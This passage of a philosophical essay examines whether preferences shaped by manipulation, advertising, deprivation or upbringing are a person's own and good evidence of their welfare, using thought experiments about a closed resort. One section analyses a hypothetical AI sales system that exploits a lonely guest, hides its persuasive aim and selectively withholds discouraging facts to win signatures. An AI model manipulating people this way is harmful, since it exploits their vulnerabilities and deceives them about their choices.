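It is hard to establish that manipulation produced the choice. Susser and colleagues point out that manipulating someone, like deceiving them, requires success, but a company may use manipulative methods on a man who would have enrolled anyway. People are also tempted to infer manipulation from the choice itself. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described various sales practices as manipulative, and the writer Sarah Skwire accused them of using that label mainly because they thought the customers' choices were foolish. Whether or not she was fair to them, the danger she saw is real. Anyone who dislikes the resort could dismiss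 all its residents by saying that nobody would choose such a life without being manipulated, so the evidence of manipulation has to come from what the company did.

#### Whether the choice is still the person's own

Joseph Raz argued that manipulation invades a person's autonomy even when it leaves all her options open. Coercion removes options or makes them worse, whereas manipulation, he wrote, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." The persuaded guest had as many places to live after talking to the AI system as before. But if Raz is right, the guest was less autonomous, because the company had interfered with how he chose.

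The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees. She argues that a manipulator doesn't take away the target's choice, because he normally needs the target to make one. She also doubts that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, because people often welcome it in courtship. Raz could accept her first point, that manipulated people still choose. Someone who is given false directions home chooses every turn herself but doesn't end up where she meant to go, and it is natural to say that the liar, not she, decided where she went. Buss's point about courtship is stronger. If a man hides his nerves and wears his best jacket to dinner, nobody thinks the woman's decision to see him again is any less hers.

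Some manipulation helps people do what they have already decided to do. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has left an abusive partner after careful thought and is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her feelings to keep her away. He would do better to find an honest way of helping her, but she decided to stay away when nobody was manipulating her, so it would be odd to call staying away his choice instead of hers.

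So the claim that a manipulated choice isn't fully the person's own is true of some manipulation and false of the rest. It is most plausible when the manipulator has misled someone about what she is choosing, or has led her away from aims that she had settled on for herself. It is least plausible when the influence is slight or supports those aims. (How to tell whether a want is a person's own is a difficult question, and it also arises where nobody has manipulated anyone.)

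#### Whether the choice is still good evidence

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein gives a reason to doubt manipulated choices that doesn't depend on autonomy. Like Mill, he thinks people usually know what is in their own interests. But when someone manipulates them, their choices may promote the manipulator's welfare instead of their own.

Manipulated choices can turn out well. Sunstein mentions people who come to love a car that a salesman manipulated them into buying, and others who quit smoking because someone manipulated them. But a good result doesn't make the choice good evidence that it suited the person. Suppose a kindly recruiter approaches only people he expects to do well at the resort, and he is right about 80 per cent of them. If he enrols nearly everyone he approaches, as the AI system did, an observer can be only slightly more than 80 per cent confident that the resort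 suits someone who has signed. Nearly all of her evidence comes from the recruiter's judgment rather than the guest's.

This half of the second step is therefore true in more cases. It fails only when manipulation still works much better on people the option suits than on people it doesn't suit. That could happen if the methods were weak, or if people with good reason to refuse usually noticed the trick.

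Whether a choice is someone's own is also a separate question from whether it is evidence of what is good for them. A loving mother might manipulate her son into a career that suits him. Because she knows him so well, an outsider has reason to think he will be happy in it, but he may resent having had so little part in the decision. By contrast, someone who drinks too much at a party where everyone is openly offering her martinis makes her own choice, but it is weak evidence of what is good for her.

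#### A weaker claim to what?

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that anyone may stop the persuaded guest by force. He is a competent adult, and it was the company that did wrong. If his brother locked him in his room, he would have suffered two invasions of his autonomy instead of one. Raz's view that coercion expresses disrespect supports the same conclusion.

This right has limits when the manipulation involved a mistake about the facts. If the company told the guest that he could leave whenever he liked, but no ship ever returns, he is like Mill's man on the unsafe bridge, and others may hold him back until he knows the truth. Feinberg's test would also justify a delay if the system had agitated him so much that he could hardly think. But feeling lonely or having given in to a guilt trip does not make someone incompetent.

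The guest loses his claim to help more easily. Suppose he asks his brother to lend him the deposit. If he were informed, his considered wish would be a good reason to lend it, even if his brother thought the resort dull. But a sales system put this plan together, so his brother can reasonably refuse to pay for it. The company has the weakest claim of all, because it can't insist that others honour a signature it obtained by manipulation. Even so, someone who released the guest from the contract would still have to let him move in if he wanted to.

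### Wants that producers create

Companies also shape what millions of people want, over years rather than weeks and without deceiving anyone in particular. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that this undermines the usual case for producing more goods. Economists defended production because it satisfies urgent wants, but Galbraith wrote that a person's wants can be urgent only if they are "original with himself". In a rich society, production creates many of the wants it satisfies, partly because people want what their neighbours have and partly through advertising. Galbraith compared someone who praises production for satisfying those wants to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel the squirrel itself is turning.

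Galbraith objected to wants created by the effort to satisfy them, whether or not the wants were silly. In his example, if demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts one morning and for chamber pots the next, there would be every reason to help him find them, unless the effort to satisfy his wants was what stirred up the demons. Galbraith concluded that people in a society with more goods can't be assumed to be better off, because they may just have more wants to satisfy.

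Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed with Galbraith that most wants come from other people. He thought only the wants for food, shelter and sex were likely to be innate. But it doesn't follow that the rest are unimportant. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody had ever written novels, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. Hayek argued that, by Galbraith's reasoning, literature and all the other arts would be worth very little.

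Hayek is right that a want can matter a great deal without being original with the person who has it. So the advertised guest's wish isn't worthless just because it came from advertisements. But part of Galbraith's argument is still right. The addict in Parfit's example seems no better off for the cravings that his drug creates and satisfies. Some advertised goods may be like that drug, if all the buyer gets is relief from a dissatisfaction that the advertisement caused. A reader of Austen gets much more than relief from wanting to read her. To judge a created want, we therefore have to ask what satisfying it adds to the person's life, and we can't learn that from where the want came from.

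Hayek also denied that producers can decide what people want. Each producer tries to, he argued, but consumers also hear from all the others and pay more attention to the example of their friends. Galbraith pointed to how much companies spend on advertising, which a later edition of his book put at about $110 billion in the United States in 1987. The spending shows that companies expect advertising to work, but each may only be trying to take customers from its rivals.

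Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could determine what people will want. He thought no producer could, but his reasons concern a market in which many influences compete for everyone's attention. They apply fairly well to the advertised guest, who presumably also saw advertisements for cruises and evening classes, but less well to the persuaded guest, who spent weeks in private conversation with one company's system and was lonely, with few friends to set him an example. Experiments are needed to measure how much either kind of influence changes what people want.

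### When sellers compete to tempt people

Hayek relied on competition to keep any one producer from controlling people's wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argues in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) that competition also does harm. A chocolate bar contains more concentrated sugar and fat than anything people ate while their sense of taste was evolving. Taste used to be a fair guide to which foods were healthy, but manufacturers have learned to make food that tastes good without being healthy. They have less incentive to make the bar healthy, because people can't taste whether it is.

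Yudkowsky makes the same argument about video games. Some players had died after days without rest. Competition could push companies to ruin their customers, he suggests, even though those customers need jobs to pay their subscriptions. A company that makes its game 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a rival's customers, forcing the rival to respond. If each round of competition made games 5 per cent more addictive, fifteen rounds would roughly double the effect. People can refuse, but resisting takes effort, and their self-control evolved to cope with much weaker temptations.

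The percentages are only illustrations, and the argument depends on what customers can notice. Restaurants compete on safety as well as taste, because diners soon find out if the food makes people ill and tell their friends. Competition will push temptation too far mainly where the harm comes slowly or is hard to trace to the product. Choosing a world is often like this. A visitor can tell within an hour whether a resort is fun, but she may take ten years to notice that she has stopped learning. If resorts compete for visitors, the one that makes the best impression in the first week will tend to win, even if people at a duller one are happier in the long run. Yudkowsky does not conclude that governments should step in, since a problem's existence doesn't show that they can solve it.

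Tempting someone need not involve manipulating them. Susser and colleagues say that friends who parade martinis in front of a man who shouldn't drink are not manipulating him, because he knows what they are doing and can choose whether to resist. Noggle would call it manipulation if the friends were trying to give him a desire they thought he had no good reason to have. On either view, competition to tempt people makes their choices worse evidence of what is good for them. When someone picks the most tempting of ten resorts, the owners may have worked hard to make temptation a poor guide to which resort would suit her best.

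Sellers can also tempt each customer differently. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein says he wanted a new definition of manipulation partly because AI and algorithms can now keep people on social media for hours.

### The advertised guest and the persuaded guest

The four accounts of manipulation give different verdicts on the advertised guest. The advertisements put her under no pressure. She always knew they were advertisements, so Susser and colleagues would probably not count them as hidden influence, unless the company had also paid for the resort to appear in her favourite films. Sunstein would be more suspicious, because twenty-five years of advertisements showing handsome people laughing by a pool gave her little to think about. Noggle's account depends on how the advertisements affected her. If she can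 hardly picture a good life anywhere else, they have narrowed her attention, but whether her desire for the resort is itself a mistake depends on how good life there really is. A hedonist and an objective list theorist could therefore agree about what the company did but disagree about whether it had manipulated her.

Her choice is probably best seen as her own, but as weaker evidence than the informed guest's. Her family have no more right to stop her than to stop the informed guest. They do have reason to suggest that she spend a few months somewhere else first, because she doesn't know what the alternatives are like.

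The persuaded guest is a clearer case. The company's system targeted him personally and exploited his loneliness. If he thought he was getting advice, its purpose was also hidden from him. Sunstein and Noggle would both need to know more about the conversations before judging it. Loneliness is a good reason to move somewhere sociable, and a friend might have brought it up too. But if the system made him feel that nobody at home would ever care about him, it left him with a false belief and a despair that his situation didn't justify.

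Susser and colleagues also think that a hidden influence is manipulation only if someone intended it to be hidden. The company may say that it only trained the system to raise enrolment, and that nobody told the system to look for lonely people. The encyclopedia sets out several possible answers, including that manipulation requires no intention, or that machines manipulate people only in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. This fits the company well, because it rewarded the system for signatures and did not care how the system got them. Whether or not anyone intended it, the system affected the guest's decision in the same way, and his signature is equally poor evidence.

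Now suppose the system says only true things. It tells the guest that residents eat together every evening, that a chess club meets on Tuesdays and that three people from his home town live there. But it leaves out that most residents lose touch with their old friends within two years, because it has worked out that this would put him off. It talks about the doctors to the next visitor, who worries about her health.

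Each of the guest's beliefs may be true, but he has a misleading picture of the whole. On Noggle's account, the system manipulates him by directing his attention to the wrong things. Sunstein gives the example of a letting agent who draws tenants' attention to the monthly rent and away from very high bills for water and repairs. Susser and colleagues agree that someone can use the truth to control another person's decisions. In their example, a man who loves martinis and worries about his weight plans an evening of drinking that he admits is a bad idea. His friends post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where they know he will see them, and he decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation because he doesn't know his friends planned it. That seems harsh on the friends, who gave him relevant facts and served an aim he already had. The company selects facts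 that serve its own aim and withholds the one the guest would most want to know.

Facts selected to persuade the guest also give him very little information. Suppose the resort has twenty real attractions and nearly everybody would like at least three of them. A system that can always find those three can truthfully make the resort appealing both to a man who would thrive there and to a man who would be miserable. Its description should therefore hardly change the guest's opinion of whether he would thrive. An adviser willing to discourage him would tell him much more, because her recommendation would mean she had looked for serious drawbacks and found none.

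Human salespeople choose their facts as well, but their customers generally know this and allow for it. The resort could give the guest the same protection by telling him at the start that it trained the system to enrol people and that it will pick whatever is most likely to persuade him. Susser and colleagues would then have no reason to call the influence hidden, and his decision would be more clearly his own. The decision would still be poor evidence if the system kept enrolling almost everyone it talked to, since people can know that someone is trying to influence them and still give in. His family would do better to tell him what the system left out and ask him to stay off the website for a month. If he still wants to go after that, his wish will deserve more weight than his signature did.

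## Preferences produced by upbringing, scarcity or design

The native was born at the resort and stayed when she could have left, and no manipulation was needed to keep her there. Her parents raised her as they thought best, her friends were there, and by eighteen she wanted the life she already had. Other people want little because they have never been able to get more. Outsiders who doubt such wishes usually suspect that the person would have wanted something better if it had been available to her.

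### The fox and the widows

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in the title chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If someone fences off the vine, these utilitarians must say that the fox loses nothing, since he doesn't want the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive.

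According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster was concerned with people adjusting to their circumstances unconsciously, which spares them the discomfort of wanting what they can't get. He saw nothing irrational in planning one's own character, as a fox would if he admitted that the grapes were sweet and deliberately cultivated a taste for lower-hanging fruit.

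The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who have grown used to deprivation. Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) repeats his best-known figures, from India in 1944, just after the Bengal famine. Widows were more malnourished than widowers, but only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers. An official who sent doctors wherever people complained most would have sent them to the widowers.

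In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who spent years with an abusive husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women had to put up with it. She eventually left, and now helps other women report violence to the police.

Nussbaum disagrees with Elster about what makes a preference suspect. She thinks it is what the preference is for, rather than how it formed. Most adults have given up a childhood hope of becoming a great singer or athlete, often without noticing, and nobody distrusts their later choice of career. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, which are real opportunities that everyone should have, such as the opportunity to be healthy, to be safe from violence and to think for oneself. If someone is used to living without one of them and says she doesn't want it, her preference doesn't count when a society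 decides what it owes people. Nussbaum gives the example of videos that taught Indian women about their options, and argues that nobody would have called it progress if the videos had taught them to hide in the house all day.

Begon points out that Nussbaum's argument threatens to become circular. Nussbaum wants the list to rest on agreement among people whose preferences are reliable, but she counts preferences as reliable only if they agree with the list. Begon's own rule is that people's rejection of an opportunity counts against including it only if they have *had* that opportunity. The rule doesn't require them to value it. If a woman turns down paid work after trying it, her choice is evidence about how much paid work matters, unlike the choice of a woman who has never had the chance.

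### "She prefers this" and "this is the best she can get"

Nussbaum also writes about Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest or waste energy on getting upset. Nussbaum took this as a sign that deprivation had affected her sense of what she was entitled to. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks Jayamma was just being sensible, and gives her preferences in order:

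1. A better job, with no feelings of outrage or frustration.
2. Her present job, with no such feelings.
3. Her present job, with those feelings.

Nobody was offering Jayamma a better job, so she made sure that she was poor but calm rather than poor and miserable. Her calm shows that she preferred this to misery, but we can't tell from it whether she would rather have had a better job.

For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose something, given the relevant information, and people can prefer something without longing for it. She is on a diet, has lost her craving for cheese and goes straight for the vegetables, but she would eat a convincing low-calorie Stilton if someone invented one. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes also preferred grapes all along, since he would have jumped for them as soon as he could reach them. This explains why it is usually better to improve people's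 lives than to reconcile them to the lives they have. Reconciling them spares them frustration, but they still go without what they would choose.

Baber gets some of this result from her definition. She counts as a preference whatever a person would choose with full information, so a woman can "prefer" an option she has never heard of, and what Baber calls a preference is close to an idealised one. Baber and Nussbaum can therefore describe the same events differently. Some malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh didn't protest about their lack of clean water until a government programme came to their village. They then demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thinks the programme challenged their preferences, whereas Baber thinks it told them what they could ask for. The women's behaviour fits both descriptions. But outsiders can still use Baber's idea, by making the better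 option available and seeing who takes it. Someone clearly prefers what she has only if she refuses the better option while knowing what it is and that she can really have it.

*Wretched Worlds*, a set of six science-fiction parables on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes two cases in which slaves refuse rescue because the alternatives are too grim. In the parables, an interplanetary corps helps enslaved species, the Betas, revolt against their masters, the Alphas. On one planet, the Alphas hold a weekly lottery and free the winner. A slave's chance of winning is one in a thousand, the same as the chance that an uprising would succeed, so nobody risks a horrible death by rebelling. On another, the Betas came from a planet of floods and famine and would have to return to it if freed. Neither group has come to love slavery, and both would presumably accept a safe way out, but a visitor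 who saw only their refusal would think they preferred to be slaves.

The philosopher Serene Khader built this distinction into her account of adaptive preferences in 2011. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and if we believe she might give it up after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. Khader warns that outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none. They may treat someone's best option as what she most wants, or fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of living well. They may also overlook a forced trade-off. For example, a woman might have unprotected sex with a husband who may have HIV because she would lose her income and physical safety if she refused.

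The reviewer objects that Khader still sometimes applies the label to people who are choosing rationally in bad conditions. If nothing is wrong with what such a person wants, it would be clearer to say that she has bad options. This seems right, and it affects what others should do. She needs better options, and trying to change her values would be useless and insulting.

### Who gets called adapted

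In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) argues that Western writers tend to imagine women in other cultures either as prisoners, who follow a custom only because someone forces them, or as dupes, who accept it completely. Her counterexample is the Pirzada women of India, who live in partial seclusion and wear the burqa in public. They complain that the burqa is hot, makes them trip into drains and makes them look like water buffaloes. They also know that seclusion has limited their education, and call themselves "frogs in a well". But they value their standing in the community, and some use the burqa to go to the cinema without their husbands recognising them. Narayan describes such women as choosing a bundle of things they want and things they don't, without the power to separate them.

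People who move to a closed world choose bundles too. A resident may love her neighbours and be bored by the films. A yes-or-no question about whether she endorses life at the resort would not capture this, and her decision to stay does not show that she approves of everything the managers do.

Narayan wants states to respect any choice a normal adult makes without serious mental impairment or outright coercion, even under heavy social pressure. She worries that a more demanding standard would give governments an excuse to interfere. She compares police who force women to remove their veils with police who chase women in the West for wearing make-up and scrub their faces. This low standard is good for deciding when to use force, but it helps much less when a sister or teacher wants to know whether a woman's wish reflects what is good for her.

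Elizabeth Barnes makes a related complaint about disability. Many disabled people say they are flourishing and would not want to be non-disabled. Barnes argues that if disability always involves lacking a central capability, Nussbaum will have to dismiss what they say as a way of coping with tragedy. Begon replies that deaf and blind people use their senses in other ways, and that much of what deaf people do lack, such as suitable schooling or work, they lack because society is designed for people who hear. She thinks this reply fails for conditions such as chronic pain, which no change in society would fully relieve.

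Even then, Begon does not think the person is irrational. She distinguishes preferences that are a bad guide to someone's well-being from those that are a bad guide to what justice requires. A starving widow who gives her food to her children may know what matters to her, and she may need their support later. It would still be unjust to give her less medical care because she is content. Others can therefore trust her judgment about her own life without treating it as a limit on what they owe her.

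Barnes's complaint also points to a bias in who has to prove that their preferences are reliable. Outsiders rarely ask whether a hearing person's preference for hearing is adaptive, even though she has never lived as a deaf person, just as someone who has always been deaf has never heard music. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, concludes that neither of the common accounts of adaptive preference supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their lives. Similarly, if the lives of the resort's natives look poor to visitors, that should not count as evidence that the natives are deceived about them.

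### Whether she endorses the wish, or how it arose

A person's wish can be a bad guide to her welfare and still be her own. According to one family of theories, whether it is her own depends on how her mind is organised now. Harry Frankfurt held that a person acts autonomously when she wholeheartedly identifies with the desire that moves her. On this view, a smoker who gives in to a craving he hates does not act autonomously, but a doctor does if she helps her patients because she wants to and is glad to have that desire. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them.

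Under these theories, people can be autonomous while living lives that others dislike. But the theories also seem to count too many preferences as autonomous. Thomas Hill described a Deferential Wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves when his job requires it and counts her own interests as less important than his. She isn't torn about any of this, so by Frankfurt's test her deference is fully her own.

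The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a harder case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who cares about little besides her work. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many other things and publishes less. The dean has brainwashers rewire Beth in her sleep so that she has Ann's values. In the morning Beth wants to work all day, and when she reflects on this desire she approves of it. If autonomy depends only on how a person's mind is organised at present, Beth is exactly as autonomous as Ann. Frankfurt accepted conclusions of this kind because he thought that what matters is whether a person identifies with her desires, not what caused her to. Most people find it hard to believe that Beth, on her first morning, is as autonomous as Ann.

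Dworkin's earlier work had tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the endorsement not result from manipulation or deception. But this makes autonomy depend partly on the past. Mele and John Christman make the past central to their accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christman first proposed that a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. He later asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how she got it.

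The earlier version gives the expected answer about Beth, who would have fought the brainwashers if she had woken up. The later version's answer depends on how thorough they were. If they also made her grateful for what they did, she can learn the whole story and feel no alienation. Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed her ability to judge and revise her own values, and left her with values she can't easily get rid of. This explanation doesn't depend on her opinion afterwards.

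Judging a preference by its history works less well when the influence began in childhood. Paul Benson describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the right look, and who spends a lot of money and time trying to fix it. She learned so early that a woman's appearance determines her worth that she would probably not have resisted the lesson even if she had watched it happening. Her desire to look right is therefore authentic by Christman's test, and Benson thinks that verdict is wrong.

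### Every standard has a history

To decide whether the student would have resisted the lesson, we have to imagine her judging it by some standard, which she also got from somewhere. If she must approve of how she acquired that standard, she needs another one to judge by, and so on back to infancy, when she had none. If people owned only the values they had chosen on the basis of values they already owned, nobody would own any.

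Susan Wolf stops the regress by appealing to something outside the person. In her example, JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to share his father's values and endorse them completely. Wolf thinks JoJo is not free, because his childhood left him unable to tell right from wrong. But her view would let the resort's critics declare every contented native unfree, as would a test of voluntariness that requires correct values.

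It seems better to ask how well a person can examine and revise the values she received. Some upbringings leave a child able to notice a good objection, imagine living differently and change her mind, while others punish her for trying until she stops. Neither child chose the values she started with, but the first is able to revise hers. This ability comes in degrees, and having it doesn't dictate which values she should end up with. It also explains why Beth's case differs from an ordinary childhood. The brainwashers bypassed values Beth already had and her ability to revise them, whereas a child has to get her first values from somebody.

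Some philosophers make decent social conditions part of the definition of autonomy, so a person in severely restrictive circumstances lacks it whatever she thinks. Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that this definition leads to perverse conclusions when people use autonomy to set limits on paternalism. If only autonomous people are protected from interference, oppressed people lose that protection because others have already mistreated them.

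### Making people content

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the rulers produce people to suit the work they will do. Technicians grow embryos in bottles, deprive those meant for menial work of oxygen, and play recorded slogans to children while they sleep. Adults who still feel low take a drug called soma. One ruler says of the citizens that "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get." The technicians prevent people from forming desires they can't satisfy, whereas Elster's fox had to talk himself out of one he already had.

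The technicians in the novel damage a menial worker even though she can wholeheartedly endorse her life and had no earlier values for anyone to override. They deprive her, as an embryo, of abilities she would otherwise have developed, including the ability to judge her life by anything except the slogans. Her contentment doesn't excuse them, because they set out to produce it.

*Wretched Worlds* describes a version of this problem in which repairing the damage would be terrible for the victims. The Alphas have genetically altered a once-free species, the Betas, to want to serve them. The Alphas torture the Betas freely, but a Beta who is sent away becomes hopelessly depressed and starves. Would-be liberators consider reversing the alteration, which their own law forbids, or killing the Betas to end their suffering, but decide to leave. The post's commentary suggests that the original species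 is in a sense already extinct and that there may be no way to save it. This gives up too easily, because a Beta who wants to serve need not want to be tortured. Stopping the cruelty and letting her keep working would be a great improvement. The wishes of living Betas also don't give the Alphas permission to breed more of them.

On a second planet, the Alphas use an airborne parasite that gives any Beta who breathes it in a compelling desire to serve. Betas recover when they stop breathing the air. When the Alphas discover the liberators' plan to evacuate people, they ask a crowd of Betas whether they want to go. The crowd unanimously refuses, and the Alphas say they "totally respect" its choice. Here, unlike on the first planet, each victim has a mind of her own to recover. Removing her briefly would let her decide without the parasite's influence. Mill similarly allows a bystander to hold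 a man back from an unsafe bridge until he knows the danger. If she then chose to return, the liberators would no longer be justified in stopping her. In a comment below the story, its author suggests stating in advance, in a kind of will, whether one would want to be rescued from a hypnotist.

### Replacing what someone cares about

The parasite's victims suffer, which makes it easier to justify rescuing them. Richard Arneson imagined a change that leaves its victim more satisfied. In his example, someone who loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking is offered a pill that would remove all these attachments. He would then want only casual sex, sermons, mindless work and television, and over his lifetime he would get more of what he wanted than he would without the pill.

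If a person's good is just the total satisfaction of whatever desires she has, he should take the pill, and someone who slipped it into his coffee would be doing him a favour. John Rawls objected that such a view treats people as "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for a more satisfying one. The objection can be developed into an argument that the pill is bad for Arneson himself:

1. What is good for someone depends on the things he cares about now, or will care about whatever others do to him.
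2. Without the pill, Arneson will never care about the sermons, so he loses nothing by not hearing them.
3. With the pill, he loses the people and projects he does care about.
4. So the pill is worse for him, even if his new desires are better satisfied than his old ones were.

The argument treats desires that never exist the way person-affecting views treat people who never exist. On this argument, the brainwashers wrong Beth even if she is happier afterwards, because they have judged her life by a standard that they installed. This explanation doesn't assume that work matters less than her other interests.

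The first step is too strong for children. Almost everything a child will care about depends on how others raise her, so the step gives parents little guidance. They can consider what will matter to her under any upbringing, such as freedom from pain and the activities she is naturally disposed to enjoy, but this leaves much of her upbringing undecided. Adults may also have good reason to replace a desire. Someone with a hopeless love might be glad to lose it, and the argument allows this because she already wants to suffer less.

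When Beth wakes up after the rewiring, her love of work is what she cares about, so the argument against rewiring her now also seems to apply to reversing the change against her wishes. On the first morning, the old Beth plausibly still has a claim, as the author of a will does. But after twenty years of work that she loves and friends she made through it, restoring the old Beth would be a second brainwashing. So a company can be entirely wrong to change people, and the people it changed can still deserve to be left as they are.

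### When the liberator is the one deceived

In the last story of *Wretched Worlds*, the Betas capture the liberator and scan her brain. They show her that it contains a chip bearing the mark of a more powerful species, the Lords of Arlak, who have given her false memories and a false mission. She thinks she came to free the Betas, but she is really there to steal them for new masters. Nobody can remove the chip without killing her, and the Lords will soon make her forget her conversation with the Betas.

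Someone who says that the natives in the story want their life only because they grew up with it has to admit that she values achievement and independence partly because of her own upbringing. She would feel just as sure of these values if they were mistaken.

The possibility that the liberator's judgment is corrupt doesn't show that nobody should ever interfere. Her judgment that it is best to go home may be corrupt too, and the Lords could just as easily have programmed an indifferent traveller who leaves every slave where she finds him. The parables' author admits to being inclined towards non-interference and suspicious of that inclination, since doing nothing is usually the easiest course. The brain scan is also open to doubt, because it comes from leaders who want the liberator to leave, and on another of the planets the masters have begun sharing their wealth with leaders like these.

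A liberator who might be deceived has reason to act in ways that do less harm if she is wrong. Offering the Betas a ship that can bring them back is safer than forcing them to board one that can't. She can also consult people whose upbringing gave them different errors from her own. If former slaves, free people from several cultures and the slaves' own dissidents all condemn the torture, one chip is unlikely to explain their agreement. They will probably agree much less about whether an idle life is wasted, so the liberator should be less confident about that.

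### Why later approval proves little

People who push someone into a new life often predict that the person will thank them later. Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they were parents. He had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He approved of the change afterward, but before the birth he had not wanted to become someone who would approve of it.

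His approval would be evidence that he had chosen well if he would have been likely to disapprove after choosing badly. That condition fails when a world teaches people its own standards. Suppose 95 out of 100 people come to approve of the resort within ten years, and 95 of the same 100 would have come to approve of a farming commune if they had gone there instead. Both worlds would have a 95 per cent approval rate, so the figures wouldn't help a newcomer choose between them.

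Regret is more informative. If a resort that encourages people to love it still leaves many of them wishing they had never come, something is probably wrong with it. Approval is also more informative when it comes from people who have since left and lived elsewhere long enough to see the resort differently, or when residents judge the resort by standards they held before they arrived. For example, a resident who says she sleeps well and has stopped drinking is reporting benefits she would have recognised before she came.

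In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul imagines a person deciding whether to become a vampire. The person's friends have all become vampires, and they say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand it. Their enthusiasm is sincere, but the bite may have produced it. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Wanting to discover this may be a good reason to become a vampire, but other people can't tell from it whether the person is better off afterwards.

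Pettigrew gives some weight to the values a person would have after the change. In his calculation for the emigrant, her high score for life abroad comes from values she will have only if she goes. If the argument against Arneson's pill applied here, those values might count for nothing while she is deciding, which seems too severe. Emigrants know that a new country will change them, many want it to, and they usually change through friendship, work and argument, all of which they can resist. Their later approval therefore deserves more weight than Beth's. But someone choosing a country who gave that approval full weight would have to prefer whichever country was best at changing people's values in its favor.

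### Children of the resort

The native was free to leave at eighteen, but she may still be choosing the best of what she can realistically get. If she has no trade and knows nobody outside, her staying shows only that she prefers the resort to arriving somewhere else alone and unqualified. Her choice would reveal much more about her preferences if she were offered a room and some training elsewhere, and a guaranteed place at the resort if she came back.

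Suppose she accepts the offer, spends a year in a city and returns. Her choice would then meet Begon's condition, because she would have had the opportunities she turned down. A year away can't undo the effects of eighteen years of upbringing, and she may have been too homesick to enjoy the city. But she could answer visitors who say she knows no better, and they would have to explain what is wrong with the resort itself.

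Whether her wish is her own depends more on how she was raised than on where. If her parents answered her questions, let her read what she liked and took her complaints seriously, she has as good a claim to her values as a child raised in the city, whose parents also chose her surroundings. If the resort's school taught that outsiders are miserable and mocked pupils who wondered about them, her wish is less fully hers, even though she endorses it just as warmly. Neither upbringing gives anyone the right to remove her by force at eighteen, because she is a competent adult by Narayan's standard and has no earlier values to restore.

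The case would be different if the managers put something in the water that made residents unwilling to leave. Others could then insist that she drink clean water for a month before they accepted her decision to stay, as on the planet with the parasite. If instead the company had selected embryos for placid temperaments, no treatment would reveal what she "really" wants, because she has never had any other temperament. People would owe her the same respect they owe anyone else, and could still forbid the company to select embryos this way again.

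The native may want her children to grow up as she did. Her contentment is a reason for others to let her stay, but a much weaker reason to let the resort decide what her children learn, since they have not chosen anything yet. As with the Amish, schooling for life outside would make it easier for the children to leave. If they then decided to stay, their mother would have better evidence about the resort than her own decision gave her.

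## How far marketing and AI change what people choose and want

The native's upbringing lasted eighteen years, while most experiments on persuasion last less than an hour. These experiments can't show what years of influence do to a person, but they can measure smaller changes. Advertising or an AI system might change what someone believes, which option she picks on one occasion, what she does out of habit, or what kind of life she wants. Only a change in the kind of life she wants would give her a lasting wish to live in a different world, though a single choice can put her in one.

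### Television advertising

Companies advertise most where and when they expect people to buy, which makes it hard to tell how much the advertising adds to sales. An ice-cream maker that advertises every July will sell more in July even if nobody sees the ads. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, addressed this problem for 288 large American brands of packaged goods by comparing sales at the same shops over time, allowing for the season and national trends. The remaining differences in advertising came largely from chance differences in the slots television stations had to sell, since a company may find cheap slots in one city and none in the next. Comparing shops on either side of a border between two television markets gave nearly the same results.

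A brand's advertising elasticity is the percentage by which its sales rise, now and later, when its advertising rises by 1 per cent. The median for the brands studied was 0.014, so a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1 per cent more. Two thirds of the estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier reviews of published research reported averages above 0.15, but these could be inflated because journals may be more likely to publish striking results. Randomised experiments in the 1980s, which are less open to that problem, found an average of 0.05 for established products.

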